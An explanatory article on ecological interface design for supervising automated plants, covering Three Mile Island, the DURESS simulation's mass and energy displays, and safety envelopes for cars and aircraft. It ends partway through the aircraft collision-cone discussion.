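# Ecological interface design: does showing operators a system's safety boundary help them supervise automation?

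## What problem was ecological interface design meant to solve?

Ecological interface design (EID) is a method for designing displays that make the constraints of a controlled system directly visible. A constraint is a relation that must hold, or a limit the system must stay within, for it to work as intended. For example, the water flowing into a tank minus the water flowing out equals the change in what the tank holds, and the pressure in a boiler must stay below what its walls can bear. The engineers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out the method in a series of papers between 1989 and 1992. They intended it for power stations and chemical plants, and other designers have since applied it to cockpits, cars and air traffic control.

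Ecological interface design was meant to help the operator of an automated plant who faces a fault that no procedure covers. Automatic controllers normally keep temperatures and flows where they should be, while the operator watches them and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this work supervisory control. Rasmussen (1969), in *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, pointed out that automating routine tasks itself creates a need for someone to supervise and check. Designers also cannot eliminate every rare fault. Kant (2016), in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, a history of Rasmussen's work, explains that a designer may not manage to list every combination of rare faults, and that extra equipment for the very rare ones may cost too much. Plants therefore keep an operator in the control room largely to handle situations that the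 existing procedures and automation do not cover.

### Events that nobody prepared for

In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) sort events by whether they are familiar to operators and whether designers anticipated them. Familiar events happen often, and operators have learned to handle them. Unfamiliar but anticipated events are rare, so operators have little experience of them, but designers have prepared for them, for example with a written procedure or an automatic safety system. For unanticipated events, operators have neither experience nor prepared help, so they have to improvise.

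People also make a different kind of error in unanticipated events. In routine work, they mostly make slips, such as pressing the wrong button when they meant to press the right one. When something unanticipated happens, they are more likely to choose the wrong action and carry it out correctly. Clear labels and well-spaced switches reduce slips but don't help people choose the right action.

Accident records led Rasmussen to study unanticipated events. In the 1960s he worked at Risø, Denmark's nuclear research laboratory, where his group first studied the reliability of reactor instruments. For the 1969 paper he read reports of about a hundred air accidents and 29 serious nuclear accidents from 1959 to 1965. Fifteen of the nuclear accidents happened at reactors, nine at chemical plants for radioactive material, and five in the shielded rooms where staff handle such material. Human action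 had set off about three quarters of the nuclear accidents, but a simple slip was essential in only three of them. In nearly all of them, he judged, the operators could have chosen and carried out the right action if they had known what state the plant was in.

He acknowledged that 29 complicated cases allow only general conclusions and that he was relying on his own judgement. The 1992 paper also reports his findings differently, describing the errors as arising in situations that designers had not anticipated or could not have anticipated. He found in 1969 that most of the accidents began in non-routine periods such as start-up, experiments and maintenance. In about a third of them, someone had departed from a prescribed procedure, which means that somebody had foreseen the danger. The records support the claim that operators could not tell what state the plant was in, but they are weaker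 evidence that nobody had foreseen the danger.

Rasmussen also observed that operators tended to distrust an instrument when it pointed to something rare and dangerous. He compared them with the French astronomer Lalande, who in 1795 noticed that a "star" had shifted between two nights, assumed he had made a mistake, and so failed to discover Neptune.

### The pressurizer at Three Mile Island

Vicente and Rasmussen's main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and it centres on a single gauge, which showed the water level in a tall tank called the pressurizer. In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core, and the pressurizer keeps the pressure up. It holds water with a cushion of steam on top, and a pipe from its base joins it to the rest of the cooling circuit, which normally contains only liquid. Liquid water barely compresses,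 so a loss anywhere in the circuit lowers the level in the pressurizer (temperature changes move the level too, because water swells as it heats). Operators therefore read the level as a measure of all the coolant in the system. *Analysis of TMI-2 Pressurizer Level Indications* (Anderson, 1986) gives the normal range as 508 to 660 centimetres on a scale of 1,016. Just before the accident the level was 569.

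At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on 28 March, a pump supplying water to the steam generators stopped, according to the President's Commission's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. With less heat leaving the circuit, pressure rose, and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened, as it should, but then stuck open. Coolant escaped, and the pressure fell until the water reached saturation, the point at which it boils at a given pressure. Steam pockets formed in parts of the circuit that normally held none. Because the pipe to the pressurizer dips and rises like the trap under a sink, the steam could not get through and instead pushed water into the pressurizer (Devanney, *A Little Background*), raising the level there while the circuit was losing water.

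No instrument measured the water in the core directly, and manuals and training had taught the operators that a high enough level on the gauge meant a full core. They kept using the gauge to infer the amount of coolant. During the accident they overrode the emergency injection system several times, turned off pumps and throttled the flow.

Several investigators later argued that the gauge must have failed, because it indicated a full pressurizer while the rest of the circuit was plainly full of steam pockets. Anderson examined the proposed faults, including heat damage and hydrogen bubbling out of the water in the measuring lines, and concluded that none could have produced the readings. The gauge was right to within about 4% of its range. Vicente and Rasmussen write instead that the operators believed the pressurizer was full of water when it was mainly full of steam. On Anderson's analysis,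 the pressurizer did fill with water, and the steam was elsewhere in the circuit.

The correction makes the example better for Vicente and Rasmussen's purpose. The sensor was already accurate, so improving it would not have helped. The level in one tank indicated the amount of water everywhere else only while the rest of the circuit stayed below boiling, and that condition no longer held. A level gauge cannot show this, since boiling depends on temperature and pressure together. Vicente and Rasmussen call this a procedural trap, in which people apply a rule that has always worked after the conditions behind it have gone, because the cue they rely on looks the same.

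Some plants' automatic equipment also relied on the pressurizer level, as the operators had. It started emergency injection only when pressure and level were both low. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its *Review of Operational Errors and System Misalignments*, told the owners of Westinghouse reactors with this arrangement to change it so that low pressure would start the injection whatever the level.

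The Three Mile Island accident may not have been entirely unanticipated. Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, an event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had started almost identically, with a relief valve that stayed open. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, gives his own account in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found the operators' training deficient. Better training, or just passing on the news from Ohio, might have prevented this accident even with the old dials still in place. Whether an event counts as unanticipated depends on what the people in a given control room know and have available, as well as on the fault. Vicente and Rasmussen's concern still stands, because there may always be another unanticipated event that no plant has yet reported.

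### Why the display should show every relevant constraint

Efforts to improve control rooms after Three Mile Island mostly worked from a list. Designers chose a set of faults, worked out what an operator would need to see to diagnose each one, and put that on the display. A fault missing from the list gets no support from this procedure, by definition. Vicente and Rasmussen start from the healthy plant instead:

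1. A plant in normal operation satisfies a set of constraints. Its builders put it together in a certain way for a certain purpose, so its variables stand in certain relations to one another.
2. A fault changes the plant, and at least one of those relations stops holding. Detecting a fault therefore amounts to noticing a broken constraint.
3. To notice it, the operator needs to see every variable that enters into the relation.
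4. Nobody knows beforehand which constraint will break. The display therefore has to show all the constraints that bear on the system's goals.

Suppose a tank has a level gauge and flow meters on its inlet and outlet. If ten litres a minute flow in and six flow out, the contents should grow by four litres a minute. If they grow by only one, the operator can tell that something is wrong, even if they had never imagined the cause, which might be a leak or a bad meter. Without the outlet meter, the operator couldn't tell whether the same slow rise was normal.

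The three measured quantities for this tank no longer balance. The missing three litres have gone somewhere, or were never there, because conservation of mass holds through any fault. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, treat this as the law's great merit because it gives an operator something fixed to reason from when the usual procedures no longer apply.

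Control engineers had already used similar logic to automate fault detection by having a computer compare the plant with a mathematical model and look for discrepancies. EID leaves the comparison to the operator, along with detection, diagnosis and response. It therefore depends on the operator noticing the information and interpreting it correctly, which the 1992 paper notes is not guaranteed by making the information available. In practice, "all the constraints" also means all those the designer knew about, and the 1990 paper acknowledges that the operator has to trust the designer.

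### The abstraction hierarchy

A large plant has far too many relations for a designer to draw them all without some order. Rasmussen had developed the abstraction hierarchy to find the relations that matter and organize them. It describes one system at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts, and each level supplies the means to the level above. He and Vicente use five levels for process plants, all of which can also be found in an ordinary central heating system.

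| Level | What it describes | In a central heating system |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Warm rooms, without danger to the household |
| Abstract function | Flows and balances of mass, energy, information or value | Heat from the boiler must match the heat that escapes through the walls |
| Generalized function | The basic functions that achieve this | Heating water, circulating it, giving off its heat |
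| Physical function | The components, what each can do, and how they connect | A boiler of a certain power, a pump, valves, radiators |
| Physical form | What the components look like and where they are | The pump is under the stairs |

Each row describes the whole system. The row above shows why a function is needed, and the row below shows how it is carried out. For example, water circulates to bring heat to the rooms, and the pump circulates it. This helps someone with a cold house find the fault, because they can start by asking which function has stopped. If the boiler is heating water but the water isn't moving, they should check the pump and valves rather than the burner.

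Conventional displays of the period mostly showed component settings and sensor values, such as the pressurizer level, which belong near the bottom of the table. Operators had to work out for themselves whether the circuit still held enough liquid to carry heat off the core, which is a question about mass and energy.

Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies of chess masters, programmers, electronics technicians and nuclear operators as evidence that people think in this way. Researchers could map the problem-solving of all four groups onto such a hierarchy, and nearly always found that people started high and narrowed down. This support is modest, because such a general scheme will fit many transcripts. Vicente and Rasmussen also warn that the data fall well short of showing that experts store their knowledge in this form.

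### Skills, rules and knowledge

The hierarchy determines what to display. How to display it depends on how people take in information, which the method describes using Rasmussen's three levels of human control: skills, rules and knowledge (SRK). Skill-based behaviour is practised movement that needs no conscious attention. Rule-based behaviour is a stored response to a familiar cue. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from a model of the system, and people need it in unfamiliar situations.

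One gauge can support skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behavior. An operator who trims a valve to hold the pressurizer level steady is using a skill. An operator who cuts the injection when the level passes a certain mark is following a rule. An operator who asks what could make the level rise while the pressure falls is using knowledge of the system, which may lead them to suspect that water is boiling.

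Reasoning of this kind is slow and laborious, and it can produce large errors. The psychologist Egon Brunswik asked people to judge size either by eye or by arithmetic. More of the people doing arithmetic got the exact answer, but their answers also varied more than ten times as widely. People also avoid such reasoning when they can. Rasmussen had electronics technicians think aloud while they traced faults in instruments, and in thirty preliminary cases they mostly made sequences of simple checks. They seldom reasoned from how the circuit worked, even when features on the screen pointed close to the fault.

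People also tend to mistake a representation of a system for the system itself. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people who worked from a diagram of possible causes of failure largely overlooked the causes missing from it, and technical experts did no better than novices. In another study, on management decisions, people with an incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram.

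Physical laws are the most useful relations in an unforeseen fault, but operators would rather not reason from them. EID addresses this by drawing the laws so that an operator can see whether they hold, much as anyone can see that a picture is hanging crooked.

### Three principles for a display

The word "ecological" refers to the work of the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals and people directly perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. For example, someone looking at a ledge sees a place to sit without measuring or calculating. Operators can't look inside a reactor and see what it allows them to do, so the display has to show them.

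Vicente and Rasmussen make fun of the conventional alternative, one indicator for each sensor, by applying it to tying shoelaces. The wearer must type commands to two robot arms while watching fifteen dials, which give the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. Tying a shoe this way would be very hard even before anything went wrong, such as a lace breaking.

Rasmussen and Vicente first proposed EID in *Coping with human errors through system design* (1989). They argued that errors are not random events that training can remove, so designers should concentrate on limiting the effects of errors and helping people recover from them. The 1992 version has three principles, one for each level of control, and a single display should satisfy all three.

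To support skills, a display should let operators act on it directly, and it should group items the way operators group their movements. Dragging a valve's slider on the screen, for example, is more direct than typing a command. The grouping is like that in written music, where a practised player reads a run of notes as one shape and plays it as one movement.

To help operators follow rules, a display should give each constraint its own cue, and that cue should always mean the same thing. At Three Mile Island, this would have meant showing the coolant's temperature and pressure against the boiling point, so that anyone could see when the coolant reached saturation. The engineer Beltracchi had already designed a similar overview display for nuclear plants. It plots the plant's heat cycle as temperature against entropy.

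To support knowledge, the display should show the work domain as an abstraction hierarchy. The work domain is the controlled system together with its purposes and surroundings, described independently of any particular task. With the whole hierarchy on the screen, an operator who sees the coolant inventory falling can follow the flows to the valve that is letting water out and think through what would happen if they closed it.

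The principle for rules is the most ambitious of the three. If a cue represents the physical law, an operator who only responds to cues should behave like someone reasoning from physics, with far less effort. When Vicente and Rasmussen published this, they had themselves tested only the principle for knowledge in an experiment, using a small simulated plant called DURESS. They listed noisy sensors and imperfect models among the remaining difficulties.

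## How are a plant's physical laws turned into a display?

DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation) is a computer model of a small plant that heats water and delivers it on demand. In their 1990 paper, Vicente and Rasmussen use it to show how ecological interface design gets from a plant's pipes to a finished screen. DURESS is much simpler than a power station but more complex than the usual laboratory task.

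The plant has two reservoirs and two supply lines. Each line runs through a valve and a pump, then splits into two branches, one for each reservoir, with another valve on each branch. The operator sets six valves, two pumps, and a heater for each reservoir. The operator must keep the first reservoir at 40 °C and the second at 20 °C, with enough water in each to meet external demand. All the controls act with a delay. Heating an empty reservoir damages it, and letting one overflow can also cause damage.

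### Finding the constraints

The designer begins by describing DURESS at each level of the abstraction hierarchy, and then gives each level a place on the screen.

| Level | In DURESS | On the ecological display |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Meet the demand for water from each reservoir, at 40 °C and 20 °C | Scales for demand and temperature, with marks for the permitted range |
| Abstract function | Mass flowing in, stored and flowing out; energy likewise, with two sources, the feed water and the heater | Shapes for the mass balance and the energy balance |
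| Generalized function | Supplying, storing, heating and removing water | Bars for the flow in each pipe and the rate of heating |
| Physical function | Valves, pumps, heaters and reservoirs | Pointers and labels for the settings |
| Physical form | Where the components are and what they look like | The layout of the plant diagram |

The links between levels show which actions have side effects. Feed water adds mass to a reservoir but also cools it, so an operator who opens a valve to raise the water level may also lower the temperature. Rearranging the pipes could not fully separate the water level and temperature goals, because temperature depends on the energy per kilogram of water.

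The shared supply lines cause another side effect, since a change to one line's valves or pump can alter the flow to both reservoirs. Giving each reservoir its own line would avoid this, but a blocked valve or failed pump would then cut off one reservoir. In DURESS, the operator can supply both reservoirs from the line that still works.

Even trained people can miss relations like these when the display leaves them out. In an experiment by Erik Hollnagel that Vicente and Rasmussen cite, control engineers often treated a process as if it were built the way the display showed it.

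### The equations

Three equations describe each reservoir. They assume that the water mixes fully and that no heat escapes through the walls.

The stored mass M changes at a rate equal to the inflow Wᵢ minus the outflow Wₒ:

dM/dt = Wᵢ − Wₒ

The stored energy E changes at a rate equal to the energy coming in minus the energy going out. Water at temperature T carries cT of energy per kilogram, counting from 0 °C, where c is the specific heat of water, about 4.19 kilojoules per kilogram per degree. Feed water arrives at temperature Tᵢ, the heater adds power Q, and the outflow leaves at the temperature of the reservoir:

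dE/dt = cWᵢTᵢ + Q − cWₒT

The temperature then follows from the energy and the mass:

T = E / (cM)

Putting the three together gives a fourth equation, for how the temperature changes:

M × dT/dt = Wᵢ(Tᵢ − T) + Q/c

The outflow drops out of this equation because water leaving a well-mixed tank takes away mass and energy in proportion, leaving the temperature of the remaining water unchanged. The inflow and the heater both affect the temperature, but the heater does not appear in the mass equation.

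It therefore makes sense for the operator to settle the water level before the temperature, because adjusting the inflow disturbs the temperature. In the 1980s, Neville Moray and two colleagues had people control a similar simulated plant, and most participants discovered this order after 12 trials. Vicente and Rasmussen expected operators to discover it sooner if the display made the dependence visible.

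### From equations to shapes

The ecological display shows the mass balance with two horizontal bars. The length of the top bar represents the inflow, and the length of the bottom bar represents the outflow. A straight line joins the ends of the two bars, and a column at the side shows how much water the reservoir holds.

When inflow equals outflow, the line is vertical and the level should stay constant. When they differ, the line leans. Vicente and Rasmussen compare the shape to a funnel. If the opening at the bottom is wider than the one at the top, more water is leaving than entering, and the level should fall.

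The shape matches the equation exactly. The horizontal distance between the two ends of the line is Wᵢ − Wₒ. The designer fixes the vertical distance to represent the density of water, ρ. Dividing the first by the second gives the lean of the line, and it also gives the rate at which the volume changes:

dV/dt = (Wᵢ − Wₒ) / ρ

This is the mass equation again, with volume in place of mass. The energy balance has the same form, so it is drawn as the same kind of shape. Its top bar has a light part for the energy from the feed water and a dark part for the energy from the heater.

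A third drawing, between the other two, connects them to the temperature. A horizontal rod of fixed length stays at the height of the water level. A diagonal line rests against the end of the rod, so it becomes steeper as the reservoir fills. Another line runs across from the top of the energy column to the diagonal, then drops to the temperature scale.

This drawing carries out the division in T = E / (cM). If the energy doubles and the amount of water stays the same, the line from the energy column runs across at twice the height, meets the diagonal twice as far along, and drops onto a temperature twice as high. If the water doubles and the energy stays the same, the diagonal becomes twice as steep and the temperature halves. An operator can also see why the water level should be steadied first. Once it is steady, the diagonal stops moving, and the operator can adjust the heater until the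 line drops onto the right part of the temperature scale.

The drawings can also help an operator find the cause of a fault. Suppose the temperature of the first reservoir drifts. If the diagonal has moved, the operator should look at the mass balance. If it hasn't, the energy must have changed, and the energy shape shows whether the change was in the input or the output. If it was in the input, the light and dark parts of the bar show whether the feed water or the heater is responsible. The operator can then check only the valves and settings on that path.

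### Why a shape can be easier to check than numbers

The lean of the line is an emergent feature, a visual pattern that several values produce together. It appears only when a line joins the two flow bars, and it changes whenever either flow changes.

Vicente and Rasmussen explain the advantage with a distinction from the psychologist Sverker Runeson. A ruler measures length, so finding a triangle's area with one also requires knowing the formula and doing the calculation. A planimeter, a device that traces a figure's outline, measures the area of any shape directly. A row of separate gauges is like the ruler. To check the mass balance from gauges, an operator has to remember that the balance exists, read two flows, subtract one from the other, and compare the result with the movement of the level. DURESS has two reservoirs with two balances each, so there are four such checks, and the values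 keep changing while the operator does them. With the drawn line, the operator doesn't have to do the subtraction or recall the rule.

Not every shape helps, though. Some researchers had favoured "object displays", which combine several values into a single figure such as a triangle. *Object vs Separate Displays for Process Failure Detection* (Buttigieg, Sanderson and Flach, 1988) compared a triangle with a bar graph whose bars together formed a strong emergent feature, matched to a relation that mattered for the task. People did better with the bars. The triangle had beaten weaker bar graphs in earlier research, so its advantage there did not come simply from being one object.

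A good match between a display feature and the relation it represents isn't always enough either. In *The Complex Role of Perceptual Organization in Visual Display Design Theory*, Sanderson, Haskell and Flach expected a well-matched feature to help people detect failures, but their first experiment found no difference between displays in speed or accuracy. They suspected that people had not noticed what the feature stood for, so in a second experiment they explained it and advised people how to use it. This time the displays differed in speed, but the fastest one lacked the well-matched feature. Some other aspect of how the eye groups the parts of a picture apparently mattered more.

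Research on puzzles has produced a similar pattern. Vicente and Rasmussen describe a well-known problem about destroying a tumour with X-rays. One team of psychologists found that a diagram did not help people solve it, but a second team got better results with a diagram that made the problem's critical features stand out.

Bennett and Flach (2013), in *Configural and Pictorial Displays*, recommend shapes like those used for DURESS, with emergent features that reflect the system's constraints, for systems governed by physical laws. For devices such as mobile phones, where the user's intentions matter more than physical laws, they recommend familiar icons. Designers have to test a particular shape on people to find out whether they will notice it.

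### A leak or a bad meter?

The following fault shows what the second balance adds. The numbers are illustrative and are not DURESS's own settings.

A reservoir holds 5,000 kg of water at 40 °C. The inflow meter reads 10 kg/s and the outflow meter reads 7 kg/s. The feed water is at 10 °C, and the heater supplies 1,257 kW, just enough to warm 10 kg/s of it to 40 °C. The stored mass should rise at 3 kg/s, but it rises at only 1 kg/s.

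One possible cause is a leak of 2 kg/s. Another is an inflow meter that reads 2 kg/s too high, so that only 8 kg/s is coming in. Operators can't tell these apart from the mass balance, because both leave 2 kg/s unaccounted for.

According to the meters, the feed water brings in 10 × 4.19 × 10 = 419 kW, the heater adds 1,257 kW, and the outflow carries away 7 × 4.19 × 40 = 1,173 kW. By the energy balance, the stored energy should therefore rise at 503 kW.

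If there is a leak, 2 kg/s of water escapes at 40 °C and carries away 2 × 4.19 × 40 = 335 kW, so the stored energy rises at only 168 kW. If the meter is wrong, the missing 2 kg/s never entered. At 10 °C it would have added only 2 × 4.19 × 10 = 84 kW, so the stored energy rises at 419 kW.

| | What the meters predict | With a leak | With a faulty inflow meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in stored mass | 3 kg/s | 1 kg/s | 1 kg/s |
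| Rise in stored energy | 503 kW | 168 kW | 419 kW |
| Energy unaccounted for | none | 335 kW | 84 kW |
| Temperature | steady at 40 °C | steady at 40 °C | rising by about 0.7 °C a minute at first |

The temperature also distinguishes a leak from a faulty inflow meter, and does so more simply. A leak removes water that is as warm as the rest, so the temperature stays the same. If the inflow meter is faulty, the heater is warming 8 kg/s of water with the power meant for 10, so the reservoir gets hotter.

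The figures of 335 and 84 kW count energy from 0 °C. Counted from 10 °C, they would be 251 and 0. The gap is 251 kW either way because it comes from the 30-degree difference between the stored water and the feed water. If both were at the same temperature, the gap would be zero and the energy balance would add no information. If the reservoir were kept at 20 °C, with the same flows and feed water, the gap would be only 84 kW, and sensor noise could hide it more easily.

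The energy balance also fails to separate some causes. An outflow meter that reads 2 kg/s too low produces the same figures as a leak, since in both cases unmetered water leaves at 40 °C. A drifting level gauge can also produce these figures, because no sensor measures the stored energy directly. A computer calculates it from the level and the temperature, so an error in the level causes an error in the calculated energy.

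The operator then needs evidence from elsewhere in the plant. The operator can also check the inflow using the flow bars, because once the flows have settled, the water passing through a pump should equal the total in the two branches after it. If a branch meter reads 10 kg/s but only 8 kg/s passes through the pump, the branch meter is suspect. To check the outflow, someone may have to look for water on the floor.

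### What each display would show

Vicente and Rasmussen designed two displays for DURESS so they could compare them. The physical display is a diagram of the plant that shows the settings of the valves, pumps and heaters, and the values the operator has to control, such as water levels and temperatures. The physical plus functional display adds to this the two middle rows that a plant diagram normally leaves out: the flows and heating rates, and the balances of mass and energy.

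The difference is clearest when a valve is blocked. On the physical display, the valve's pointer points to "open", and the operator has to work out from a falling level that something is wrong. On the physical plus functional display, the flow bar beside the open valve reads zero.

With the leak in the example, an operator using the physical display would see the level rising slowly and the temperature steady at 40 °C, neither of which looks like a fault. To notice the leak, the operator would have to know how much water each valve setting normally lets through, add up the inflows, subtract the outflow, and time the rise of the level. Even an operator who suspected a problem could not check the measured inflow, because the display doesn't show it.

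With the faulty inflow meter, an operator using the physical display would see the temperature climbing and would probably respond correctly by turning the heater down. The false reading couldn't mislead them directly, because this display doesn't show it. Adding measurements to a display gives the operator more information to reason with, but also increases the chance that some of it is wrong.

On the physical plus functional display, either fault would appear first in the mass balance. The top bar reads 10 and the bottom bar reads 7, so the line leans as it should for a rise of 3 kg/s, but the level climbs at only a third of that rate. The operator would then check the energy balance. If the stored energy is also rising at a third of the rate its line indicates, the cause is a leak or something that looks like one. If it is rising at about five sixths of that rate, a faulty inflow meter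 is more likely.

The display shows a leak as a broken mass balance, as the method intends, but noticing it is less direct than the term "direct perception" suggests. The line's slope comes from the two flow meters and shows how fast the level should be changing, while the column shows how the level is actually changing. To detect a leak, the operator has to compare the slope with the column's movement, which takes a while, especially in a large reservoir that fills slowly. A second line showing the measured rate of change would make the check quicker, because the two lines would coincide unless the reservoir was leaking.

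Vicente and Rasmussen presented their screen as a first prototype and expected experiments to improve its form. They thought a designer could work out by analysis which variables the operator needs, and should use experiments only to find the best way to show them. The DURESS equations support this up to a point, since no experiment is needed to show that a mass balance requires an inflow, an outflow and a level. But the two DURESS displays differ both in which variables they show and in how they show them, so if people do better with the fuller one, the cause could be the extra variables, the shapes, or both.

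## What is a safety envelope, and how is it calculated and drawn?

The mass and energy balances on the DURESS display can reveal a fault, but they don't show how close the plant is to harm. Suppose a reservoir has room for another 30 kg of water and is gaining 3 kg/s, while external demand fixes the outflow. The operator shuts the inlet valve, but the valve takes 15 seconds to act. At that rate the reservoir would gain 45 kg in that time, so it overflows. Until then, inflow minus outflow equals the gain in stored water, so the mass balance looks normal. A small leak breaks the balance even when the level is far from any limit.

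A display can therefore show the system's safety boundary as well as the relations that hold in normal operation. The boundary is the edge of the safety envelope, the set of states from which an operator can still avoid harm. The reservoir crossed it when it had room for another 45 kg, five seconds before the operator touched the valve.

The DURESS screen marked the permitted range on some scales, but such marks don't reflect how fast a value is moving or how long the controls take to act. In 1992, Vicente and Rasmussen left safety boundaries to future research. They listed risk analysts' limits for safe operation and regulators' rules as further constraints that operators have to respect, and suggested that a display might add them through "multiple layers of visual form".

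### The field of safe travel

James Gibson, the psychologist whose work gave ecological interface design its name, had described a safety boundary for drivers half a century earlier. In *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, Gibson and Crooks (1938) described driving as keeping the car inside a "field of safe travel", the region ahead that it can enter without hitting anything. The field contains a minimum stopping zone, which is the distance the car needs to stop. This zone grows with speed, and driving begins to feel dangerous as the zone approaches the size of the field.

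According to Gibson and Crooks, drivers keep the ratio of field to zone constant, so better brakes alone will not make driving safer. For example, a driver with 150 m of clear road and a stopping distance of 75 m has a ratio of two. If new brakes cut the stopping distance to 50 m, the driver soon learns this and accepts 100 m of clear road, which reduces the spare distance from 75 m to 50 m.

In *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) interpret the field of safe travel as an early attempt to describe what control engineers call constraints on a system's state. The state has to include speed as well as position because a heavy moving object can't stop at once. They also report that later researchers found the information needed to judge these constraints in the angles that objects cover in the driver's view of the road and in how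 fast those angles grow. Unlike a control-room operator, a driver can therefore see the boundary to some extent without instruments.

### Drift towards a boundary that people cannot see

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, applied the idea of a boundary to whole organisations. He described people at work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company fails economically; beyond the second, the workload is unacceptable; and beyond the third, performance is no longer functionally acceptable and an accident may follow.

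Inside this space, people have considerable freedom in how they do their jobs, and they keep trying small variations, which he compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Managers push for lower cost, which moves the work away from the economic edge, and workers find ways to save effort, which moves it away from the workload edge. Over time, the work therefore tends to drift towards the edge where accidents happen.

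People often don't notice how close they have come to the safety boundary. Hazardous plants have several independent defences, so neglecting one has no visible effect. A person's safety margin also depends on which defences other people have already weakened. Rasmussen gives the example of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies had overloaded their vehicles, the ferry had carried too many passengers, and managers had put the crew under time pressure. Each group was solving a local problem, and none could see the whole situation.

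He also cites court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl as evidence of the same drift. These cases support his account of how an accident can build up, but because they all ended in disaster, they can't show how often organisations drift this way and then stop, or never drift at all.

Rasmussen considered three remedies:

- Engineers can widen the margin between normal work and the boundary. He expected people to adapt and use up the extra margin, as in his examples of radar and anti-lock car brakes. If the redesign also makes the loss of control more sudden, safety may get worse.
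- Managers can run safety campaigns. These push people back from the boundary, but only for as long as the campaign lasts, because the pressure to save money and effort never stops.
- Designers can identify the boundary, make it visible, and let people practise working near it.

He thought the last of these the most promising. He expected it to improve efficiency as well as safety, because working close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on a large margin that shrinks unpredictably. Rasmussen also argued in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* that competing companies constantly adapt and optimise, and so need visible indicators of where safe conditions end.

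The observation about brakes raises a problem for this proposal. If drivers use up the extra margin that better brakes give them, operators might also move closer to a boundary once they can see it. Rasmussen accepted that they might, but his case depends on operators being safer near a boundary they can see than near one whose position they have to guess. Experiments can test whether pilots move closer to a boundary when it is displayed.

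His proposal also requires someone to know where the boundary is. A shipping company's boundary depends on the decisions of many people in different departments, and no equation gives its position. Engineers can, however, calculate the boundary for a single vehicle whose motion they understand well.

### The formal definition

To define the envelope, an engineer has to specify the state of the system, the actions available, and the states that count as harm. Let x be the state and u the action. The laws of motion determine how the state changes:

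dx/dt = f(x, u)

Let F be the set of unsafe states, such as those in which a car is touching a wall. The envelope S is then

S = { x₀ : some available course of action u(t), starting from x₀, keeps x(t) outside F at all later times }

Control theorists call such a set a viability kernel. A state belongs to the envelope if at least one course of action avoids harm, whether or not the operator is currently taking it.

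Consider a car heading straight for a wide wall, with a driver who can only brake. Its state consists of its distance D from the wall and its speed v. If the brakes can slow it at a rate a, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. The envelope is therefore every combination of distance and speed for which

D ≥ v² / 2a

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with braking of 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 900/12 = 75 m. At 60 m from the wall, the car has already been outside the envelope for half a second. A display that only checked for broken relations would show no problem, because the car has not hit anything, the brakes work, the speedometer is accurate, and the car is obeying the laws of motion.

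Full braking from 60 m is still worthwhile, because the car hits the wall at about 13 m/s instead of 30. The envelope shows where the driver can still avoid the collision, but it does not show how severe a collision would be.

The boundary's position depends on the engineer's assumptions. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to 150 m. If the driver takes a second to react, the car travels another 30 m before it begins to slow. If the driver can steer round the wall, the envelope may be larger because more actions are available. The displayed boundary will also be wrong if the speedometer or the braking figure is wrong.

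Another difficulty is that the obstacle may also move, so the engineer must decide whether "safe" means safe against anything the other vehicle might do, or only against what it will probably do. Air traffic displays usually use the second definition and assume that the other aircraft will keep its present speed and heading.

### Two aircraft on a collision course

The solution space diagram is an air traffic display that marks which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict. Researchers at Delft University of Technology developed it from a cockpit display for pilots who must avoid other traffic without help from a controller. *Design of an Ecological Vertical Separation Assistance Cockpit Display* (Heylen, van Dam and colleagues, 2009) describes the space that must stay clear around each aircraft as a coin-shaped protected zone, generally extending 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000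 feet vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict if one will enter the other's zone unless one of them changes course.

Earlier systems had a computer predict how close the two aircraft would come and warn the pilot if the distance was too small. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that the pilot received a warning or an instruction but could not see the reasoning behind it. They wanted to draw the problem itself, which takes three steps.

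The first step is to look at the situation from the other aircraft, usually called the intruder. If the pilot's own aircraft has velocity v₁ and the intruder has velocity v₂, the pilot's aircraft moves relative to the intruder with velocity

vᵣ = v₁ − v₂

We can now treat the intruder as standing still, with a circle of radius R around it. If vᵣ points at the circle, the aircraft will enter it.

The next step is to find which directions point at the circle. Draw two lines from the aircraft that just touch the circle, one on each side. A line that touches a circle meets its radius at a right angle. The aircraft, the centre of the circle and the touching point therefore form a right-angled triangle, with the distance d between the aircraft as its longest side and R opposite the angle at the aircraft. That angle is

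α = arcsin(R/d)

Every relative velocity that points within an angle α of the line to the intruder leads to a loss of separation, and these velocities form a cone 2α wide. With R = 5 and d = 50 nautical miles, α is about 5.7 degrees, so the cone is about 11.5 degrees wide. The cone widens as the aircraft approach each other, to about 23 degrees at 25 nautical miles and 60 degrees at 10 nautical miles.

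The cone is not yet much use to pilots, because they choose their own aircraft's speed and heading and rarely think in relative velocities. Some pilots, especially those with military training, do know that they may collide with another aircraft if it stays on a constant bearing.

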